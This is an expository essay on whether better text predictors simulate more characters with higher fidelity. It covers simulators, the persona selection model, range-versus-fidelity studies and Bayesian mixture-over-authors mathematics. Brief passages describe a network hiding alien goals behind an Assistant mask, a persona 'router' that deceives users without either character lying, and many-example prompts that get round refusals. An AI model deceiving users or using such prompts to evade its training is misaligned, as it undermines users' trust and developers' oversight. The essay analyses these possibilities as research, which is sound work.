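# The argument that better text predictors simulate more characters more faithfully

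## Language models as predictors of text and players of characters

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It learns mostly from text written by people, and what comes next in a text depends a good deal on who is writing it. Several researchers have therefore described language models as playing many characters, continuing a text as different writers and speakers would, with the familiar chatbot as one of those characters.

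The argument about scale is that if predicting text involves predicting authors, a model that predicts better should be able to play more characters and play each more accurately. A character is any writer or speaker, real or fictional, whose text a model continues. A model's range is the number of distinguishable characters it can produce. Fidelity is how closely the text for one character matches what that person, group or fictional figure would write or choose. A model can have wide range without high fidelity, for example if it produces a thousand recognisable voices but gets most of them slightly wrong.

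### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the text so far, or context, and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token.

A language model is trained to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really follows would have received a little more probability. The loss is the model's average surprise in bits per token, and a lower loss means better prediction. The surprise for a token to which the model gave probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at probability one half, 3 bits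 at one eighth, and 0 bits at probability 1.

Suppose a text breaks off after the words "It was raining when I got home, so I hung up my wet". If the writer is keeping a diary in London in 1890, "cloak" is a fair guess for the next word. If the writer is a teenager posting from a phone, "hoodie" is much better. A model can only tell which writer it is from the text before this sentence. If that text gives no clue, the model's best prediction is a mixture over authors, which is an average of what each possible author would write next, weighted by how probable that author is given the text so far.

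To generate text, a program repeatedly runs the model, draws one token from its distribution and appends that token to the context. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It has no particular tendency towards truth or helpfulness. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam paper.

### From base model to chat model

Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by prompting alone. They write the opening of a dialogue, with a description of a helpful AI and some sample exchanges, and let the model continue the AI's turns. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a 2021 prompt that consisted of fourteen earlier conversations in which the AI behaved helpfully. Software around the model inserts the user's messages and hides the labels that mark each speaker's turn.

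Commercial developers go further by post-training the network. They run it on many dialogues and adjust its weights so that its replies come closer to what they prefer, partly through reinforcement learning, in which human raters or another model score the replies. The result is a chat model. Marks and colleagues distinguish two things that people conflate in everyday speech. The AI assistant is the whole deployed system, and the Assistant is the character whose turns in the dialogue the model writes.

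### Simulators and simulacra

The pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Until then, AI safety theorists had mostly sorted imagined future systems into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out commands and tools that do one job. In janus's view, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 fitted none of these categories well, because it could behave like any of them, or like something else, depending on the prompt.

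janus instead proposed the category of simulator, a model trained to predict its data and regarded as a rule for continuing whatever text it receives. The things that appear when the rule runs are called simulacra. Characters are the most interesting simulacra, but the objects and weather in a simulated scene are simulacra too. janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics. These laws govern a student sitting an exam, but the student's failure doesn't show a limit of the laws, since a better-prepared student could pass under the same ones. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 primarily reflects the character and situation that the prompt set up. janus concluded that researchers who tested the model with a single prompt kept underestimating it, because another prompt often did better. Elicitation, the way one gets a character or an answer out of a model, therefore affects any measurement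 of what the model can do.

janus also stated what the post calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to a ceiling that the model's own power sets. There is no corresponding floor, so a very strong predictor should still be able to write a fool.

Readers of the post have argued for years over the word "simulator". On a strong reading, the network predicts text by internally running a model of the world, including the writer, forward in time. Critics find this implausible because a model also has to predict text such as the answer to a sum, where solving the problem directly looks more useful than imitating the person who wrote it down. On a weaker reading, the simulation is just the process of sampling from the model, where the text is the state and the network supplies the rule that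 leads from one state to the next. Most of what janus says about characters requires only the weaker reading, which leaves open how the network arrives at its predictions.

### Models of agents

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial internal representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents the text mentions. On his account, those representations then help to cause what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind helps to cause what the person says.

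One of his illustrations is a short text about Pat, who is watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted that both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first, and the model added that this was incorrect. (The samples came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, so they do not show a pure base model.)

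To show why prediction might lead to such behaviour, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type is not stated in the text. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles he sampled from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the even split in the training data. A simple linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it produced A-type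 propositions 89% of the time.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, and so does the network's output from one sample to the next. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no beliefs about its little world but can take on the beliefs of one author at a time. He extends this to real models, whose training text comes from people who disagree with each other but are mostly coherent within a single document. He cautions that human authors do not write by listing propositions, and he describes the evidence from real models as covering "narrow slices" of belief and desire.

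### Several characters held open

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took up the subject because it is hard to discuss chatbots without words like "knows" and "wants", which suggest a human mind. Their solution is to say that the system plays the role of someone who knows or wants things. They circulated the idea in May 2023 and published it in *Nature* that November. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that the role-play framing permits anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

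In the simple version of their account, the prompt describes a part and the model plays it, drawing on the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in its training text. If the conversation starts to resemble a familiar story, such as one about a jilted lover or a rogue computer, the part changes to fit. Even false statements can be in character. If a model's training ended before the 2022 World Cup and it names France as champions, it is playing a knowledgeable person in 2018.

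The authors think this version makes the model too much like an actor who has studied one role beforehand. They prefer janus's picture of a superposition of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far. They explain it with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player chooses the object at the start, but a chatbot doesn't choose one and only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. Every answer rules out some objects, and if the user gives up, the model names one that is left. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had chosen an object at the start.

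On this account, characters work as the objects do. Many characters fit the text early in a conversation, and each new sentence narrows the set, though not necessarily to one. The uncertainty about the wet garment in the rain has the same structure, but someone else was writing that text, whereas here the model's own output helps narrow the set.

### The persona selection model

All three accounts centre on text prediction, while most people only ever meet chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, addressed that gap in February 2026. They claim no originality, and they credit Andreas, janus and Shanahan and colleagues among others. Their persona selection model has two parts:

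1. In learning to predict text, a model becomes able to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data.
2. Post-training refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, and users of a chat model are mainly dealing with that persona.

"Persona" is their word for a character. They illustrate the first part with a story that a Claude base model continued. In it, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write that ending, a model has to track what Linda believes, what David wants, and what sort of author would tell the story.

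The formal statement in *The persona selection model* puts the second part in terms of probability. A base model has learned a distribution over personas, and this includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a desired reply $y$ and serves as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would say $y$ gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would say something else lose it. Written as Bayes's rule, the idea is

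$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \times P(\text{persona}).$$

The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can continue to shift, so the Assistant may differ between contexts. The theory also allows a model to reply outside any character, learn skills that no persona in the training text had, or play a character badly. A novelist who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write chemists who are wrong about it too, and Marks and colleagues explain some of the stranger errors of chat models in this way. They support the theory with evidence from models' behaviour, their internal representations and the way narrow training affects unrelated behaviour.

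### What stands behind the character

janus saw no evidence that GPT-3 was an agent whose one interest was playing roles, as some users had come to describe it, and considered such an agent an extra hypothesis. An agent that cared about predicting text well should try to make its texts easier to predict and should resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Base-model training gives no incentive for either, because the network generates no text during training and nothing scores the consequences of its output. Shanahan and colleagues agree that it is "role-play all the way down". They say that a user who provokes a chatbot into threats has found another character that the training text supports, not the system's true self.

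Andreas's claim requires the network to contain representations of authors that a researcher could find and alter. Shanahan and colleagues, by contrast, take no position on whether the characters exist inside the network in any form, and offer their vocabulary as a way of describing behaviour. They also limit their account to base models, and warn that reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

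Marks and colleagues leave open whether a chat model has goals beyond those of the Assistant character, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end is the "shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network has its own alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, another human-like persona might play the Assistant as an actor plays a role. That persona could be unfaithful to the role, like an actor playing Hamlet who uses the soliloquy to ask for better pay for actors.

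They also consider a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which persona appears. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive the user even though neither character lies, and someone who understood both characters perfectly would still miss the deception.

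### Where scale comes in

Of these writers, janus comes closest to making the argument about scale. janus reasons that if the loss keeps falling, a model must in the limit learn every pattern that language records, and that one could then prompt it for an interactive version of any real or fictional person in the training text. But janus allows that training may never reach that limit, because some predictions may be too hard to learn or the text may hold too little information. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic likewise says that an "accurate enough" predictor must learn to simulate the characters in its text, but does not specify how accurate is enough. Andreas expected models like those of 2022 to represent agents incompletely, partly because a person's complete state of mind would not fit into the few thousand tokens of context such models could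 read. Marks and colleagues leave the question of how their theory depends on scale to future research.

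## The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument about scale, but their work supplies most of the steps. The argument is as follows, with each step's type of claim in brackets.

1. What comes next in human text depends on who is writing or speaking (empirical).
2. A predictor that infers the writer therefore reaches lower loss than one that ignores the writer (mathematical).
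3. Training finds networks that do so by representing traits of writers (empirical).
4. Text sampled from such a network behaves like the character it represents (empirical).
5. Stronger predictors are stronger partly because they represent more writers in more detail (empirical, with a conceptual question about what counts as more writers).
6. Post-training leaves this ability in place (empirical, with a conceptual question about what counts as an ability).

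Premises 1 to 5 lead to the conclusion that a base model that predicts text better can produce more characters, and each one more faithfully. Premise 6 extends this conclusion to chat models. If post-training destroyed the ability, the conclusion would still hold for base models.

### Which premises the sources state

janus states premise 1 in observing that "human text records a wide range of differently-motivated agentic behavior". The three types of author in the toy encyclopedia that Andreas built make the same point in miniature. He also comes close to stating premise 2 when he writes that "a reliable LM must infer the likely author of a prefix", where an LM is a language model and the prefix is the text so far. One of his examples is a text that sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so a model can't rely on having read many such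 texts. To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a person with that belief would think. Once one grants premise 1, premise 2 follows from probability theory, and a short calculation gives the size of the gain.

A lower loss does not by itself show how a network achieved it, so the argument needs premise 3. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues infer representation directly from prediction, writing that continuing Barack Obama's speeches "requires having a model of Barack Obama". Whether it does depends on how good the continuation has to be, since a weak network could produce a passable one from stock phrases. janus calls GPT a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning insofar as training has produced a network that does what the training objective rewards. Andreas expects networks to represent authors for the same reason that they represent grammar,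 which nobody labels for them either. But he adds that learning hidden causes without labels is hard, and that in decades of work on grammar it has often settled on the wrong ones.

Andreas's claim that a model's representations of an author are "causally linked to LM prediction" is weaker than premise 4, because a representation of an author can affect the model's text without making it resemble anything the author would write. janus goes further, saying that as a predictor approaches the optimum, its samples become "increasingly statistically indistinguishable from training samples". *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes a similar claim for models trained to convergence on enough representative data. In that limit, premise 4 is nearly a theorem, because the model's text has the same distribution as human text. Actual models fall short of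 the limit by an unknown amount, so for them the premise needs evidence.

Premise 5 is that improvements in prediction bring more and better characters even before loss reaches its limit. Nobody states this outright, and it goes beyond what janus argues. janus argues that a model would learn "all patterns represented in language" in the limit of falling loss, but doesn't address the order in which it would learn them. A model could improve for a long time at predictions that have little to do with writers, such as the year in a timestamp, which janus mentions.

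Andreas offers some indirect support for premise 5. His paper opens with a GPT-3 story whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, even though she always made it for them when they were a child. No author with coherent beliefs would write this, and he thinks such failures account for a large fraction of models' bad output. If so, a model would have to keep better track of authors to avoid them, which is roughly what premise 5 says. Yet he also gives "many reasons to expect" that the current approach to building models will fall short of representing complex beliefs.

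Marks and colleagues come closest to stating premise 6 when they write in *The persona selection model* that "post-training does not change this overall picture", by which they mean the picture of a network that simulates an Assistant. Premise 6 is stronger, because it requires that the chat model can still play every other character as well as it could before post-training. janus leaves the effect of reinforcement learning to later posts, and Shanahan and colleagues call its effect on their own account "unclear".

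### More characters or better ones

These writers also don't separate range from fidelity, although a model can improve in one without improving in the other. Suppose four villagers each answer ten yes-or-no questions, and a researcher asks three models to answer as each villager would.

- Model A gives the same ten answers for everybody, and they agree with each resident on seven questions.
- Model B gives four different sets of answers, but each set still agrees with its resident on only seven.
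- Model C gives just two sets, one for each pair of like-minded neighbours, and agrees with every resident on nine.

Model B has four times the range of model A and the same fidelity. Model C has half the range of model B but higher fidelity.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found a similar divergence among eight chat models. They wrote 1,144 fictional profiles with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had the models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person. Their fidelity score is the rank correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and its level in the answers. To measure what they call coverage, they drew a neighbourhood around each of 2,058 real people's answers in the space of possible answers, then calculated the share of neighbourhoods that contained at least one simulated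 person.

Fidelity rose from 0.81 to 0.94 between the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, while coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The fall was not steady, as a 30-billion-parameter version had a coverage of only 0.44. MiniMax-M2-Her, which its developer built for role-play, failed differently. By one estimate, its answers varied in more independent ways than those of the real respondents, but it reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods and its fidelity was 0.41. The people it simulated were highly varied but resembled neither their profiles nor the real respondents.

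Xiao and colleagues' fidelity score checks only whether simulated people are in the right order, so a model can score well by exaggerating the differences between them. People simulated with high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 4.2 standard deviations in the smaller Qwen3 model and 13.7 in the larger one. The paper compares these figures with differences between ordinary groups of people, where 2 already counts as huge. This comparison is a little harsh, because the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed population, sorted by score, would differ by about 4 of these standard deviations. Only the larger model's gap is therefore remarkable. That model followed its instructions more reliably, but it may have moved further from how people actually answer.

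Whether range grew or shrank with model size also depended on the task. On 131 moral scenarios, the same increase in size roughly doubled the estimated number of independent ways in which the answers varied, from 15 to 32. All eight models had been post-trained, so none of these results tests premise 5 for base models.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

The argument's conclusion is about what a model can produce, which may differ greatly from what it produces by default. Andreas recounts an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered truthfully about 38% of the time, and large models did worse than small ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised the figure to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below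 20%, though neither prompt contained any information about the questions. These results support janus's warning about testing with a single prompt, since a researcher who used only the ordinary one might have concluded that larger models had less knowledge.

In chat models the default is typically the Assistant, as *The Assistant Axis* confirms for several models. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) gives a formula that captures the difference between ability and default:

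$$E_p(\theta; c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\,[\,s_p(x, y)\,].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $c$ for the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), $x$ for the user's message and $y$ for a reply. The score $s_p$ measures how strongly a reply expresses persona $p$, and the formula averages this score over the replies the model would give. The average may be low under the default system prompt and high when $c$ includes an instruction to adopt $p$.

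Here, the model's default means the value of $E_p$ under its usual prompt, and its ability means the highest value that any prompt achieves. Nobody can try every prompt, so experiments only give a lower bound on ability. A chat model that plays a character badly from one description may still play that character well when given a sample of the person's writing.

Premise 6 is about ability, so it allows post-training to change the default completely, as long as some prompt can still bring the other characters back. The version of Bayes's rule in *The persona selection model* makes this plausible, because training examples that reduce a character's weight do not remove the character unless they rule it out entirely. Marks and colleagues use this to explain how a prompt can get round a chat model's refusals. Enough examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests outweigh what the model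 learned about the Assistant in post-training.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* takes the opposite view, that post-training "removes the natural flexibility" with which base models adopt a personality to suit the context. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence for premise 6. Persona vectors are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. For the four traits studied, the vectors found in base models still steered the post-trained ones, though post-training had changed how strongly the models expressed each trait. However, a model could keep every trait and still become worse at combining them into a particular person.

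The answer may also change over time. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will generally make chat models less like their base models.

### Why characters are hard to count

Premise 5 is that stronger predictors represent more writers, which suggests that one could count them. Whether this is possible depends on how a model stores characters. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes a model that absorbed a great many characters in training, and claims that "All possible simulacra already exist in the simulator". On this view, the model stores each character separately and a prompt selects one, so a larger model would presumably have room for more.

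Alternatively, a model might store a modest number of traits and combine them as the prompt requires. Ten traits with three levels each give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ characters, and an eleventh trait triples the number. janus leans towards this view, arguing that most prompts that produce coherent behaviour never occur in the training text. In janus's account, a model that learns language learns to combine familiar parts, so it can animate "a functional infinity of configurations". Shanahan and colleagues also write of "an infinity of characters".

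The two pictures imply different effects of scale. If a model stores portraits, it can add new ones without improving the old ones, and it should do badly with people who appear nowhere in its training text. If it combines traits, learning a new trait can improve both range and fidelity, because it splits each existing character into several more specific ones. The combined characters may also include people the model has never read about. Measurements of how few dimensions characters vary along bear on the choice between the pictures, as does the timing of learning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the directions for all four traits were present within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's training, and later training refined them. Better prediction after that point at most made the model's version of those traits more precise.

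If two models can each simulate infinitely many characters, counting those characters doesn't help compare the models. A usable measure of range has to count characters that a judge can tell apart, so the result depends on the judge and on how much text it sees. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a classifier as the judge. Models with assigned personas wrote 145,090 posts and comments, and the classifier had to identify which of 43 personas had written a given text. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for random guessing, and 50.8% of the time when tested only on the output of one model, Gemma. This shows that the models did not write in a single voice, but the personas may still have been unrealistic, since a classifier could identify a simulated nurse just because she keeps mentioning the hospital.

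Counting the descriptions in the prompts would give a much larger but less meaningful number. Even if each attribute had only two possible values, the 26 attributes in Xiao and colleagues' profiles would allow about 67 million different people. But the models' free-form introductions of these people included gender only 89% of the time, age 30% and social class 23%, so two profiles that differ only in class may produce the same character. Coverage of the real respondents grew slowly as the number of profiles rose from 50 to 1,100, and stayed far below that of a human sample of the same size.

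A character also has to be recognisable when it appears again before it adds to a model's range, so not every distinguishable text counts as a new character. Xiao and colleagues had each simulated person introduce themselves three times. With MiniMax-M2-Her, the three introductions differed from each other almost as much as introductions by different people, which means much of the model's apparent variety was noise.

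Philosophers face a related problem in counting how many minds, if any, a language model has. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider whether to count by conversation, by persona within a conversation, or by persona across a whole model. Only the last method matters for range, because a thousand conversations with the same character add one character to the total.

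## How much prediction improves when a model tells authors apart

Premise 2 can be made exact under some idealised assumptions. Suppose that every document has one author, that each author writes a fixed share of all documents, and that each has a definite probability of writing any given token after any given text. Suppose also that an ideal predictor has all these shares and probabilities and unlimited computing power, and lacks only the name of the author of the document it is predicting.

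### The mixture over authors

Let $a$ stand for a possible author and $x_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a document. The ideal prediction for the next token, $x_{t+1}$, is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_{1:t}) \; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a).$$

The last factor is the probability that author $a$ would write $x_{t+1}$ at this point. The factor before it is the author's weight, the probability that $a$ is the author given the text so far. The sum $\sum_a$ adds these products over all authors. Before the first token, each author's weight is $p(a)$, the share of documents the author writes.

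Bayes's rule updates the weights as text arrives:

$$p(a \mid x_{1:t+1}) = p(a \mid x_{1:t}) \times \frac{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, a)}{p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})}.$$

The denominator is the probability the mixture gave the token, so an author's weight rises whenever that author was more likely to write the token than the mixture predicted. If the wet garment is a cloak, the London diarist's weight rises and the teenager's falls.

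*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* describes human dialogue with the same formula, except that the sum runs over states of a speaker, which include emotions, beliefs and goals. Training pushes a model towards this mixture. A model's average loss on human text equals the ideal predictor's loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones and is zero only when they match. A model that ignores the author therefore has a higher loss than the ideal predictor wherever authors differ and the earlier text gives some clue to who is writing.

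### Two authors and one spelling

Two authors are equally likely to have written a document that contains the word "grey" or "gray" twenty times. The first picks "grey" with probability 0.9 each time, and the second with probability 0.1. They otherwise write identically.

A predictor that ignores authorship keeps the two weights equal whatever it has read. It gives each spelling a probability of one half and so pays 1 bit per choice. A predictor that has the author's name from the start pays an average of

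$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

The mixture starts out no better than the first of these predictors, but it improves quickly. After one "grey", the first author's weight is 0.9, and the probability of another "grey" is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After three in a row, the weight is $0.9^3 / (0.9^3 + 0.1^3) = 0.9986$. The mixture's average loss is 1 bit on the first choice, 0.68 on the second and 0.59 on the third, and it then approaches 0.469.

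| Predictor | Bits per choice | Total for 20 choices | Total for 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the author | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Infers the author (mixture) | falls from 1 towards 0.469 | at most 10.4 | at most 94.8 |
| Has the author's name | 0.469 | 9.4 | 93.8 |

The mixture's total loss over a document is at most 1 bit higher than that of the predictor given the author's name, however long the document is. The mixture's advantage over the predictor that ignores the author keeps growing as the document gets longer.

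### Why the author's name adds so little

The 1-bit limit is a case of a general bound. The ideal probability of a whole document $x$ is a sum over all authors, so it is at least as large as the single term for the real author, $a^*$:

$$p(x) = \sum_a p(a)\,p(x \mid a) \;\geq\; p(a^*)\,p(x \mid a^*).$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns probabilities into bits of surprise and reverses the inequality:

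$$-\log_2 p(x) \;\leq\; -\log_2 p(x \mid a^*) + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(a^*)}.$$

The left side is the mixture's log loss on the document, and the first term on the right is the log loss of a predictor that is given the author's name. The last term, averaged over all authors, is $H(A) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(a)}$, the entropy of the author variable $A$, which measures how uncertain the author's identity is before reading the document. Knowing the author in advance therefore reduces the ideal predictor's loss by at most $H(A)$ bits per document on average.

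For a million equally likely authors, $H(A)$ is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. This is the most that a byline can help a predictor that already has a perfect model of every author and can usually work out which one it is reading. The improvement from modelling the authors is the gap between the first two rows of the table, and $H(A)$ does not limit it.

The exact saving from knowing the author's name is $H(A) - H(A \mid X)$, where $H(A \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the author that remains after the whole document, $X$. The saving is less than $H(A)$ if the document doesn't fully identify its author. For a 50-token forum post, the maximum saving is 0.4 bits per token, twenty times higher than before, but such a post rarely contains enough evidence to single out one author in a million.

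By the same arithmetic, a short persona description leaves much about the person open. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, and a prompt that gives someone's sex and one of eight equally common age groups supplies 4. Two runs from the same short description may therefore produce incompatible details. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* treats each run as a sample of a different person who fits the description, so it does not count the incompatibility as a model error. The paper advises experimenters who want consistency to add each new detail to the prompt before they ask anything else.

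The theory of how models learn from their prompts includes a bound of the same form. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) divides the ideal predictor's error into two parts, one from learning what the training documents have in common and one from working out the source of the current document. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey with later revisions, the error is at most $\log(N)/\tau$ when there are $N$ possible sources and the context is $\tau$ tokens long. With a million sources and 1,000 tokens, this is again 0.02 bits. In a simpler linear case, the first part of the error shrinks as the number of training documents grows, but the second shrinks only with the length of each document. More training can therefore improve a model's estimate of the population of writers, but the model still needs some of each new document to identify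 its writer.

Real documents can have more than one author. In a forum thread with ten participants, each new speaker can add up to another $H(A)$ bits to the total loss, though usernames reduce this. A network also has to estimate each author's starting weight. If it gives an author a weight of one in a billion when the true share is one in a million, its loss on each of that author's documents is about 10 bits higher. A literal mixture over a million authors needs a million separate predictions for every token, so any real network has to find an approximation that takes less compute.

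### How different authors have to be

The gain depends on how much the next token varies with the writer (premise 1). The two spellers differ a great deal, so knowing the author reduces the loss by 0.531 bits per choice. If each used their favourite spelling with a probability of only 0.6, the reduction would be 0.029 bits. Three "greys" in a row would then raise the first author's weight to just 0.77, and modelling the authors could reduce the total loss over all twenty choices by no more than 0.6 bits. For many tokens, such as the answer to a sum, the writer makes hardly any difference.

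The example also bears on premise 3. The odds in favour of the first author are $9^{g-r}$, where $g$ is the number of times "grey" has appeared and $r$ the number of times "gray" has. A network could therefore make the ideal prediction every time just by counting spellings, without anything one would call a picture of either author. With two authors and one habit, the counts contain as much information about who is writing as such a picture would. With thousands of habits that tend to occur together, a compact summary of the writer seems more efficient, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks use one.

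### In-context learning as inference

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this ability with a mixture like the one over authors. In its example, GPT-3 reads that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then gives "Polish" the highest probability after "Marie Curie was". Short biographies usually give a name and then a nationality, so a model that has learned to recognise such biographies can recognise the same pattern in the prompt.

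The hidden variable in their theory is a "concept" that governs a whole document. They don't discuss authors as such, but a writer's habits would be one kind of concept. After $n$ examples, the mixture multiplies the weight of a rival concept $\theta$, relative to the right one $\theta^*$, by $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log ratio, per example, of the text's probability under $\theta$ to its probability under $\theta^*$. If this average tends to a negative number, the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially and the prediction comes to depend almost entirely on the right concept. In the spelling example, each "grey" divides the second author's relative weight by nine.

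Prompts don't look like training documents. After giving a nationality, a biography goes on to an occupation, but the prompt jumps to another name, and every such jump is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the most likely answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, if each example contains enough evidence against every rival concept to outweigh the misleading evidence from the jumps. A rival that fails this condition must make predictions close to the right ones, so mistaking it for the right concept adds little prediction error. In the cases they analyse, the upper bound on this added error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the length of each example.

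Training rewards a model for telling two writers apart only to the extent that they write differently. If two people have quite different convictions but would produce nearly the same text, the model can use one representation for both with almost no increase in loss. A simulation of either person could then give very inaccurate answers to questions about those convictions.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five artificial concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Networks trained on these documents predicted more accurately when their prompts contained more and longer examples. A network trained on just one concept did not benefit from examples. Variety alone was not enough either, because a network trained on text with every possible transition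 between tokens, but in random order, also did not benefit.

In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were absent from training. The proofs assume that the model has learned the right concept, so by analogy in-context learning would fail for a writer from outside the training population. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might still handle a new pairing of familiar parts if it learns semantics and syntax as separate parts of a concept. This is a version of the trait-combining picture of characters, and their experiments give no evidence for or against it.

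One result complicates the link between loss and inference. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers reached the same loss of 1.33 on held-out text, but their accuracy with prompts was 81% and 85%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise. However, an older type of recurrent network had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%, possibly because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text about equally well but differ in how well they identify the source of unusual text, and a prompt that describes a persona is also unusual text.

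The main reply to the Bayesian account is *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). It tests the martingale property, which a Bayesian predictor must satisfy on data whose order carries no information. The predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after generating one more item itself. In the spelling example, the forecast for "grey" after one "grey" is 0.82. If the predictor then generates "grey", the forecast rises to 0.89, and if it generates "gray", the forecast drops to 0.5. The weighted average is $0.82 \times 0.89 + 0.18 \times 0.5$, which is 0.82 again.

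Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They describe their results as "falsifying the hypothesis that ICL is Bayesian" (ICL is in-context learning). That seems right if the hypothesis is that models follow Bayes's rule exactly. But a network can violate the rule and still achieve most of the improvement in the table, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes other work in which transformers closely mimicked a Bayesian predictor. None of this affects Premise 2, which concerns what an ideal predictor gains. A violation could matter more for simulation than its effect on loss suggests. A Bayesian predictor's own output does not, on average, shift its weights towards any particular author, but a model that breaks the rule might drift from one character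 to another simply because its own output is in its context.

### What a rare writer is worth

Average loss barely changes when a model learns to predict a rare writer's style. If a style accounts for one token in a million, and a model of that style predicts those tokens 0.5 bits better than a generic model does, learning it lowers the average loss by $0.000001 \times 0.5 = 0.0000005$ bits per token. A test set of ten million tokens would contain about ten in this style, far too few to measure the improvement. Even learning a thousand such styles would lower the average by only 0.0005 bits per token.

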